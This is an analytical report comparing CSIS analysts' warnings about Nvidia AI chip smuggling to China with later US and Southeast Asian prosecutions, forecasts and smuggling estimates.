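# CSIS warnings about Nvidia chip smuggling to China, compared with the enforcement record

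## What the CSIS analysts warned of, and when

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for building and running artificial intelligence (AI). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. Sellers need an export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given country, buyer or use. At first, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. Most of these chips come from Nvidia, an American designer that by one estimate made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China when the controls began.

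The new export controls, like earlier ones, could be evaded. A buyer could order through an intermediary, or a dealer could send goods to a destination or user other than the one declared, which is called diversion. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a private research institute in Washington, wrote about this risk from the first week of the controls. CSIS had hired him in April 2022 from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he directed strategy and policy (CSIS, 2022). On 3 April 2023 it launched the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, later renamed the Wadhwani AI Center, with Allen as director and $5 million from Romesh Wadhwani, a technology entrepreneur and CSIS trustee (CSIS, 2023). CSIS has since named Aalok Mehta, who previously worked at Google and OpenAI, as director.

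CSIS takes no institutional positions, so its analysts speak for themselves. People in other CSIS programmes wrote about some of the same gaps as Allen. Allen's most specific early warning came half a year before the Center existed.

### The October 2022 controls and the A800

The rule that BIS announced on 7 October 2022 covered a chip only if it met two thresholds, which Allen described within days in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. The chip had to perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and have an interconnect (the link over which chips exchange data) of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The interconnect threshold limited the rule to chips that data centres wire together in large numbers to train AI models, and excluded video-game hardware. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and its successor, the H100, met both thresholds.

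A chip that stayed under either threshold remained legal, and Nvidia could make one quickly. Its chips carry small electrical fuses that the company can blow after manufacture, normally to isolate a defect. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow the interconnect to just below the threshold, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a slowed H100, took some redesign. Allen recounted this history in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* in March 2025, drawing partly on government sources. Officials had assumed that a new chip for China would take the usual several years to develop, and that Chinese customers would have to use the V100, a chip from 2017, in the meantime. Former officials told Allen that the administration understood its mistake by December 2022. The administration did not act until October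 2023, and in the intervening year Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though that figure includes chips with little use in AI. Allen had not anticipated the workaround either. His October 2022 report described the interconnect test but raised no concern about a chip designed to stay under the threshold.

According to the technology news outlet The Information, whose reporting Allen relied on, the A800 and H800 performed so similarly to the A100 and H100 that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale. A buyer who could order an H800 openly, with a warranty, had little reason to pay a smuggler for an H100.

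On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the agency believed that chips designed to pass it could train AI models nearly as well as the banned ones. BIS now measured total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. It also measured performance density, or processing power per square millimetre of silicon, to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of one large one. The A800 and H800 failed the new test. Nvidia responded with a weaker chip for China, the H20, but Chinese buyers no longer had a legal substitute for the H100, so it matters whether a forecast of smuggling was made before or after that date.

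### What Allen said between 2022 and 2024

Three tests help in judging these statements against the later record: whether the analyst made the statement before the evidence was public, whether events could have proved it wrong, and whether it came from Allen's team, another part of CSIS, or someone elsewhere. A forecast can pass the first two. A report of known events fails the first, however accurate it is, and a recommendation fails the second because it is advice, not a prediction.

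In October 2022 Allen wrote that Chinese organisations could change shell companies, which have little or no business of their own, "in a matter of days or weeks". Export Compliance Daily reported the remark within a week in *With New Controls, Job of BIS Growing 'Exponentially' Harder*. Allen's remark came in a passage about the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations to which exporters may not send controlled items without a licence. Allen complained that BIS had been too slow to list Chinese chip designers such as Cambricon. The remark described what evaders could already do, and the next sentence urged that the Commerce Department gain the power to move equally fast. Allen also had a precedent from 2015, when the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its Xeon chips to Chinese military supercomputing centres. Shell companies kept buying the chips, and China's National University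 of Defense Technology went on to build new supercomputers with them.

Elsewhere in the October 2022 report, Allen came much closer to a forecast. He pointed out that the new rule covered any company operating in China, but not a Chinese-owned company operating in, for example, India. He asked readers to imagine several Chinese cloud companies buying 10 percent more AI chips than they needed for dozens of data centres abroad, then smuggling the surplus home. The scenario easily passes the first test, since nobody had yet reported anything of the kind. It does less well on the second, because Allen gave no date or probability and it is hard to think of an event that would have shown it to be false. It did identify a gap in the rules. A year later BIS extended the chip controls to companies headquartered in China wherever they were buying, which closed off the lawful purchase at the start of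 Allen's scenario.

Allen made two other claims in October 2022. He saw "every reason to suspect" that China and Russia were massively increasing their spending on evasion, but conceded that nobody could reliably measure it, so the claim cannot be checked. He also expected Chinese companies to find it "especially difficult" to evade the controls on chipmaking equipment, because the machines depend on spare parts and on visiting engineers from the supplier. This second claim could be checked, and it was not very accurate.

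Ten days after the Center opened, Allen (2023), in *China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that Chinese evasion was "significant and growing". He said that the equipment controls were the easiest to enforce, and that China evaded the controls on American chips most flagrantly and "too often succeeds". These claims describe the present, so they count as a report, but they were thinly supported for AI chips. Allen's evidence was the American electronics that investigators had found in Russian weapons in Ukraine, and interviews with BIS staff about the state of their databases. The A800 was on open sale in April 2023. Two years later, Allen wrote that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling from before October 2023.

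By the end of 2023 the update had taken the A800 and H800 off the market, so a warning about smuggled chips would have been timely. Allen did not give one in the interview that The Wire China (2023) published on 10 December. He spoke of the need to "plug the leaks", meaning gaps in the rules and machines that American companies had kept selling to Chinese chipmakers because the rules allowed it. His closest reference to diversion was that spare parts for those machines are much harder to trace than the machines themselves. He was fairly satisfied with the controls on AI chips, saying that the Commerce Department had done "a lot to plug the hole". The following month Allen and Adamson (2024), in *2024 AI Policy Forecast*, called the success of the controls in slowing China "mixed" because of a Huawei smartphone with an advanced chip made in China, which was unrelated to smuggled Nvidia hardware.

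*Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, Allen's December 2024 CSIS paper on that month's new rules, discussed front companies again. Industry sources had told CSIS that Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and other Chinese firms had built a network of shell companies and partner firms, which they used to keep acquiring American equipment and components by deceiving the exporters. This passage reports known events and concerns chipmaking equipment, so it is weak evidence that Allen was then warning about smuggled H100s. It is also evidence against his October 2022 expectation that the equipment controls would be especially hard to evade.

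### The DeepSeek report of March 2025

Allen's fullest statement on chip smuggling came on 7 March 2025, in the CSIS report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Industry sources had told him that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. He cited The Information, whose journalists had interviewed participants in eight separate smuggling networks in mid-2024, each of which supplied evidence of transactions worth more than $100 million. He also cited Wall Street Journal reporting that smugglers were by then moving Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation. A month later, he gave a House committee the same account in much the same words (Allen 2025, *DeepSeek*).

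The passage describes events that were already known. The press investigations came first, by about eight months for the eight networks, and Singapore had already arrested three people over alleged chip smuggling when the report appeared. Allen was open about his sources and did not present the passage as a prediction. He added a start date of early 2024, which he attributed to unnamed industry sources. If that date is right, large-scale smuggling began within months of the ban on the A800 and H800, as one would expect from the argument about motive. But he published the date more than a year after the fact.

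The report does make some forecasts. Allen wrote that preventing large-scale smuggling would be "exceedingly difficult", that export controls could at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, and that China had "a reasonable expectation of success" for as long as Congress underfunded BIS. The last forecast depends on BIS's funding, which can be checked against later events. By March 2025, though, expecting smuggling to continue took much less foresight than expecting it to start would have taken in 2022.

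### Rented chips

A Chinese company can also use controlled chips without possessing them. It can use them in a data centre over the internet, usually by renting them, and the October 2022 controls required no licence for this remote access.

The CSIS work on this gap came from William Reinsch, who held the Scholl Chair in International Business, and Margot Putnam, an intern there. Neither belonged to Allen's Center. In CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, written in 2023, they took up a Financial Times report about iFlytek, a partly state-owned voice-recognition company that the United States had blacklisted in 2019 for its role in the surveillance of Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang. iFlytek could not buy A100s, so it rented time on them through third parties. Reinsch and Putnam thought the gap unusually hard to close, because BIS had long avoided deciding whether cloud computing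 was a good or a service. They set out four options:

- do nothing for the time being, and see whether the problem grows;
- require cloud providers to obtain a licence to serve all customers, all Chinese customers or selected Chinese customers;
- ban Chinese access only to cloud services within US jurisdiction that run on controlled chips;
- require a licence according to what the customer means to do with the computing, facial recognition for example.

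They judged a licence based on the customer to be the most practical because BIS already had the systems to run it. But they also saw that regulators would have to keep catching up as companies on the lists changed their names, which is close to what Allen had written about shell companies. Most of the piece reports a case already in the newspapers and then makes a recommendation. It contains one forecast, a safe one, that further gaps in the controls would probably come to light.

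In June 2023, *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, also described both smuggling and cloud rental. It cited a press figure of 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips already in China. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* repeated the figure that autumn next to a sentence about smuggling, so it is easy to mistake for a count of smuggled chips. Chinese firms had bought A100s lawfully before the controls, and DeepSeek's parent company alone had more than 10,000 by mid-2022, so the figure is weak evidence of how many chips had been smuggled.

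Allen's own team wrote little about remote access. In his October 2022 scenario, cloud companies smuggle chips into China, whereas a Chinese company renting chips remotely would leave them abroad. The team's long report of March 2025 touches on renting only in passing, when it says that DeepSeek had probably bought or rented more computing capacity. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, the team's January 2025 paper for CSIS, discusses cloud services among the American technologies whose spread abroad Washington had to decide on, but it does not warn that Chinese companies would rent the chips they could not buy.

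### Forecasts made elsewhere

Two papers from October 2023 made the kind of forecast that is missing from Allen's statements, with numbers and a date. The first came out on 4 October, thirteen days before the update. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put the number of controlled chips reaching China in 2023 in the hundreds, with a 95 percent range of 25 to 5,000. They then asked how many chips smugglers could move in 2025 if people linked to the Chinese state set out to do it on a large scale and governments took no new countermeasures. They worked through two scenarios:

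| Scenario for 2025 | Central estimate (chips) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Many shell companies in several countries place small orders with distributors | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 |
| A few working cloud companies act as fronts and order in bulk from Nvidia or server makers | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 |
| Overall view | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 |

The cloud-company scenario resembles the one Allen had described a year earlier, but adds a quantity. Grunewald and Aird expected it to cost smugglers less than using many small shell companies. They estimated that smuggling costs would reduce the computing power a buyer got for each dollar by about 3 percent, compared with 20 percent using the shell companies. They put the probability that more than 25,000 chips would be smuggled in 2025 at about one in five. The ten countries they thought most likely to be transit points included Singapore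 and Malaysia.

The second paper, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, followed on 24 October 2023. Erich Grunewald was an author of both papers, and the second, written with Tim Fist of CNAS, built on the earlier work, so the two are not independent forecasts. Grunewald and Fist again estimated that smuggling in 2023 probably involved hundreds of chips and plausibly the low thousands, and they attributed it more to independent entrepreneurs than to the Chinese state. They expected larger and better organised efforts later, for three reasons. More capable AI would make chips a higher priority for the Chinese state, industry and military. The export-control thresholds were fixed while chips kept improving, so the gap between what China could buy and what everyone else could buy would widen. The world's stock of controlled chips would also grow, creating more opportunities to divert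 them. They estimated that a concerted effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year.

These forecasts were probably wrong on quantity. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, credits CNAS with expecting the growth in smuggling and estimates that about 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, with a 90 percent range of 110,000 to 751,000. The central figure is above the top of Grunewald and Aird's range for that year and about fifty times their central estimate. The size of the error is uncertain because Epoch AI's figure comes from a model that draws on press reports and on allegations that courts have mostly not yet tested. Grunewald and Aird had listed a smaller legal supply of chips in China as one of the factors that would increase smuggling, and the A800 and H800 were still on sale when they published.

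## Front companies and false paperwork in the criminal cases

Between August 2025 and October 2026, the US Justice Department announced at least six criminal cases over advanced AI chips bound for China, naming 16 people and one company as defendants. Two press tallies are lower. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five cases and 14 defendants, and Faisal's *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) counts four cases and 11 people.

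The dollar totals are even less reliable. Faisal's $974 million appears to combine servers that allegedly reached China, shipments that the authorities partly stopped and, for a case in Tampa, the money that came from China. It also seems to include $510 million for the largest case, against Super Micro employees and a broker. If it instead counted the $2.5 billion in servers that the middleman in that case allegedly bought, the total would be about three times as large.

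| Case and date announced | Alleged value | Chips | Intermediary | Transit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | H100s, by Epoch AI's count | ALX Solutions, California | Singapore, Malaysia | Two people face charges; no pleas at the first hearing |
| Tampa, November 2025 | $3.89 million received from China | 400 A100s exported; H100s and H200s stopped | Janford Realtor, Florida | Malaysia, Thailand | Four people face charges |
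| Houston, December 2025 | At least $160 million, exported or attempted | H100, H200 | Hao Global, Texas; straw buyers | Not named | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| New York (Super Micro), March 2026 | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted | H100, H200, B200 | Unnamed Southeast Asian company | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
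| Georgia, March 2026 | $170 million order, never completed | Not named | Companies based in Thailand | Thailand | Three people face charges |
| Los Angeles, October 2026 | More than $300 million | Not named | EarthMade Computer, California | Malaysia, Singapore | Lui faces three charges |

Most of the claims below are allegations. The exceptions are the guilty pleas of Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, in Houston, and of Ting-Wei Sun, the broker in the Super Micro case. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing due on 18 February 2026. EconoTimes also mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but it does not name the case, so it is unclear which prosecution the ruling weakened.

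### Disguising the buyer

In most of these cases, prosecutors allege that the paperwork listed a buyer or destination that an American company could legally sell to. Shipments to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence at the time, so falsely listing either country as the destination was enough to get a chip out of the United States.

The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes one of the simplest schemes. ALX Solutions was founded near Los Angeles shortly after the licence requirement was introduced. According to the complaint, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang used it to send at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China rather than from the supposed customers, and included one of $1 million in January 2024.

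Despite its name, Janford Realtor, the front company in the Tampa case, never took part in a property deal. Two of the defendants owned it, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). They and a third defendant allegedly found customers in China, then placed orders through Janford and another US company, as Fortune (2025) reported from the indictment. Prosecutors allege that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s, a later version of the H100.

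In the Houston case, prosecutors describe straw buyers who claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Workers at several US warehouses allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist, and the export papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts. Fanyue Gong allegedly directed the relabelling. Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed that they would not mention China. Both men pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial, according to The Wire China. Many of the chips were the same model that the government was allowing to be sold to China, a decision in the news on the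 day prosecutors announced the case.

False paperwork did not always get an order through. In October 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers, 600 of them containing a controlled chip, for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company, and certified that they were not going to China. He paid more than $20 million towards the order in January 2024, then asked the seller to add two associates to an email discussion of its compliance review. The seller noticed that one of them, Stanley Yi Zheng, had a company in China, and that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the email. The chipmaker tried to verify the buyer in Thailand and could not. The order fell through, as did an attempt to buy another 500 servers through a second Thai company in April 2024. This is the clearest example in the six cases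 of suppliers' checks working, though the defendants' carelessness helped.

Greg Lui's alleged scheme ran over much the same period and did get servers to China. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors accuse Lui of using false paperwork and shipping through third countries. His company, EarthMade Computer, allegedly bought the servers, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore and then re-exported them. According to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026), two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. An FBI official went further than the charges, saying Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. The announcements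 in the other five cases generally do not name the final user.

The dates in these cases complicate the argument that smuggling had little purpose before October 2023, while Nvidia's A800 and H800 were still legal in China. Prosecutors say the ALX exports began in October 2022, the Georgia conspiracy in May 2023, and Lui's scheme in 2023. Some people evidently saw a market for smuggled chips earlier than Allen's sources suggested. But none of the announcements gives a volume for the period before October 2023, and the Georgia defendants never obtained a server. The cases therefore don't contradict Allen's narrower claim that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before that date.

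### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a company in San Jose, California, that builds servers around Nvidia chips. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

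The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out how the scheme allegedly worked:

1. Liaw and Chang, working with brokers who had customers in China, told executives of a Southeast Asian company which servers to order. Prosecutors call this buyer Company-1.
2. The defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records to show Super Micro that Company-1 would use the servers itself.
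3. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
4. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say the group diverted at least $510 million worth of them to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they give no firm figure for the rest that reached China. According to court papers quoted by Epoch AI, Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers, and most of them went to China. If the allegations are correct, the group diverted between $510 million and about $2.5 billion worth of servers through Company-1.

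By August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff were auditing Company-1. They recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 claimed to keep its purchases. The real servers had already left for China. Some of the same replicas reappeared before a Commerce Department inspection. On 18 December 2025, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Sun also allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

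Allen's March 2025 report had already cited press accounts of inspection fraud. Inspections were by then a familiar obstacle to smugglers. The Information had described a $120 million order in 2024 that was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. The replicas that prosecutors describe came after Allen's report, so he had drawn attention to a kind of deception that was still in use, although he was repeating journalists' findings, not making a prediction. The indictment adds that the group tried the same props on a government inspection.

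Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November. AsiaOne's article of the same title (2026) lists conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States among the four counts. The March indictment contained only those three. The plea agreement requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sun is under home detention in New York until sentencing on 8 September 2027.

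The plea is the strongest evidence so far that servers went to China through this route, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Super Micro's board. He is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and has not appeared in court.

Super Micro is not a defendant. In March it put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended its relationship with Sun, and said the alleged conduct broke its policies, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. In August it said that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme and that it was working with investigators, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

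### Insiders at the suppliers

Allen's warnings about front companies assumed that the front would deceive the supplier, and the CSIS analysts had not foreseen that someone at the supplier might direct it. If the Super Micro allegations are true, one of the company's co-founders did. That would have made the scheme harder to catch, because senior people knew what the company's compliance staff would want to see. The group allegedly deceived those staff too, so Super Micro appears in the case as both the source of the scheme and one of its targets.

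Taiwanese prosecutors have made a similar allegation about an Nvidia employee. On 24 August 2026 the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office indicted nine people, including Super Micro employees, over 130 B300 servers, which contain some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan, surnamed Zhang, the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report. It was the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China, a small quantity compared with the Super Micro case. The two indictments suggest that the insider problem extends beyond one company, although neither has yet led to the conviction of a supplier's employee.

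One defendant in the Tampa case had been a consultant to Corvex, an AI computing company that was about to go public, and was moving into a job there. Corvex told Fortune that it had no part in the alleged activities and had withdrawn its job offer.

According to *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026), US officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a new compliance post reporting to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board. Huang was due to face questions on export controls in the House the next day and in the Senate on 3 December. Reporting directly to the board might help if managers are the problem, but it would not by itself show Nvidia where a chip goes after a distributor or server maker sells it.

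### How much smuggling the cases account for

Prosecutors charge what they think they can prove, so the cases cannot show the total amount of chip smuggling. Researchers have tried to estimate it in three different ways.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It models the same two routes as Grunewald and Aird, shell companies and cloud-company fronts, using many different values for the uncertain inputs. The estimates range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. Smuggled chips would have provided about 10 percent (range 1 to 40 percent) of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models. The paper also reports 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers described implied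 around 100,000 H100s, but the paper describes those data as patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total computing power. Epoch AI used two methods. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had been diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave a median of 700,000.

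The two sides agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because each depends heavily on guesses. For the chips going missing, the most important guess is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI put it at 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the dealers, Epoch AI borrowed much of its method from CNAS, so the two organisations' estimates are not independent.

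C4ADS, a nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, counted cases instead of modelling a total. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low because they include only chips named in the documents. The totals are useful mainly because they come from trade and procurement records rather than prosecutors' allegations.

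Most of the criminal cases are very small next to these estimates. Epoch AI's list of diverted or missing chips totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Los Angeles case of 2025, the Tampa case and Hao Global together account for about 3,500 of them, or just over 1 percent. Super Micro accounts for half, and most of the rest belongs to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The total therefore depends heavily on how much of the Super Micro indictment one accepts. If the list counted only the $510 million that prosecutors say went to China in the spring of 2025, and assumed the same mix of chips, the Super Micro entry would fall from about 141,000 to about 29,000.

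The Hao Global entry shows a similar gap between the value cited in the charges and the chips delivered. Prosecutors put the exports and attempted exports at $160 million or more, and authorities seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the wider investigation. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China, based on the plea deal.

### Why prosecutions have increased

All six announcements came within about fourteen months. This could mean that smuggling grew, that investigators became better at finding it, or both.

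The dates of the alleged crimes suggest that better detection is at least part of the explanation. Lui's scheme allegedly ended in 2024, almost two years before the arrest. The Georgia defendants' orders had collapsed by 2024, and prosecutors charged them in March 2026. A surge of cases in 2026 therefore partly reflects what smugglers were doing two or three years earlier. Lui's case appeared after Epoch AI published its list, so the list does not include it. At more than $300 million, the case supports Epoch AI's assumption that sizeable schemes had escaped notice.

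There are also good reasons to think smuggling increased. The October 2023 rules removed the legal substitutes for the best chips, and in April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion in chips over the next three months. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme became more brazen over time, and their $510 million figure comes from that spring. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is about two-thirds higher than its 2024 estimate of 169,000 chips.

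That rise alone is weak evidence that smuggling grew. The range for 2024, from 66,000 to 440,000, overlaps widely with the range for 2025. Half of the method also starts from publicly alleged cases, so better detection could raise the estimate. The market evidence avoids this problem, but journalists published fewer counts of Chinese dealers in 2025 than in 2024, so Epoch AI had to widen its assumptions. Most likely, both smuggling and detection increased. Estimating how much each contributed would require data on how many overseas buyers officials inspected each year and how often the chips were missing.

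## Singapore, Malaysia and computing rented abroad

Five of the six US cases involve a buyer or a stopover in Southeast Asia. Malaysia is named in three of them and Singapore in two. Grunewald and Aird listed both countries in 2023 as likely transit points. Both governments opened investigations in the first half of 2025. Singapore has since charged several people with fraud, but neither government has shown in court that restricted chips went on to China. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres in the region, which has generally been legal.

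### Nvidia's sales to Singapore

Allen noted in a March 2025 CSIS report that customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its latest fiscal year, but shipments there accounted for only 2 percent. That January, American lawmakers had singled out Singapore in a letter urging strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China.

The billing location is only where the customer receives the invoice, so the gap doesn't mean that most of the chips sold to Singapore disappeared on the way there. A multinational can pay through its Singapore office and have the chips delivered to a server factory in Taiwan or a data centre in the United States. Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, addressed the question in parliament in February 2025. He said that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than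 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and that the rest of the billing involved no shipments into the country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

The gap between billing and shipping is also too big for smuggling to explain most of it. Nvidia's revenue that year was about $130 billion, which puts the gap at roughly $20 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which would be worth about $6 billion at $35,000 each. Even if companies in Singapore had paid for all of these chips, the purchases would account for less than a third of the gap.

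Nvidia's figures could also miss real smuggling through Singapore. Most of the alleged schemes involved buying finished servers from companies such as Dell and Super Micro, and Nvidia would probably record those chips as sales to the server maker, wherever that company was billed. Allen mentioned the gap alongside the three arrests in Singapore in arguing that governments were taking smuggling more seriously, but he did not claim that the gap proved diversion. He thought Singapore might be worried about its place in the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set licensing tiers for AI chips worldwide.

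### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating in February 2025, after an anonymous tip that servers exported to Malaysia might contain Nvidia chips. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said the tip had not come from any foreign government. On 27 February prosecutors charged three men over servers valued in press reports at about $390 million. Alan Wei Zhaolun was the chief executive of Aperia, a group of Singapore companies, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. The third man, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

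The charge was fraud by false representation. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Breaking an American export rule is therefore not in itself a crime there, but lying to a supplier about who will use a server can be.

Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly told Super Micro twice in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies. Li's alleged account resembles the cloud-company front that Grunewald and Aird had described a month earlier. A company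 that rents out computing makes a good cover because it has an obvious reason to order expensive servers in bulk.

The first alleged lies came within weeks of the October 2023 rule, which fits Allen's account that large-scale smuggling was under way by early 2024.

Prosecutors charged Lim in April 2026. In July they charged four companies, added money-laundering charges against some of the individuals, and blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. On 13 November they charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 offences. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes these as consenting to money laundering by Superphi and NJ Global Financial, two companies in which Shi held senior positions. The companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. If Aperia resold that many servers, it was not their end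 user, so the new charges may strengthen the original ones. At about $280,000 a server, the price in Greg Lui's case, 917 servers would cost around $260 million, more than the alleged value of four of the six US cases.

By mid-November 2026 Singapore had charged five people and six companies. To convict them of fraud, prosecutors must prove that they lied to American and Taiwanese suppliers, but not where the servers ended up. Investigators traced servers from Singapore to Malaysia, but Shanmugam said in March 2025 that the final destination was unknown.

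### Malaysia's investigations and permit rule

Malaysian police opened an investigation in April 2025, after US allegations that buyers were diverting AI chips through the country. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026), police were examining whether smugglers used Malaysia as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies took part. As of early December 2026, the investigation does not appear to have led to any charges.

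In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export US-origin high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. This gives Malaysian prosecutors a domestic offence to charge, which Singapore's prosecutors lack when a case involves only re-export. But a permit rule works best on companies that declare what they ship. It also applies when chips leave the country, so officials cannot use it to find out which companies have imported chips and should still have them.

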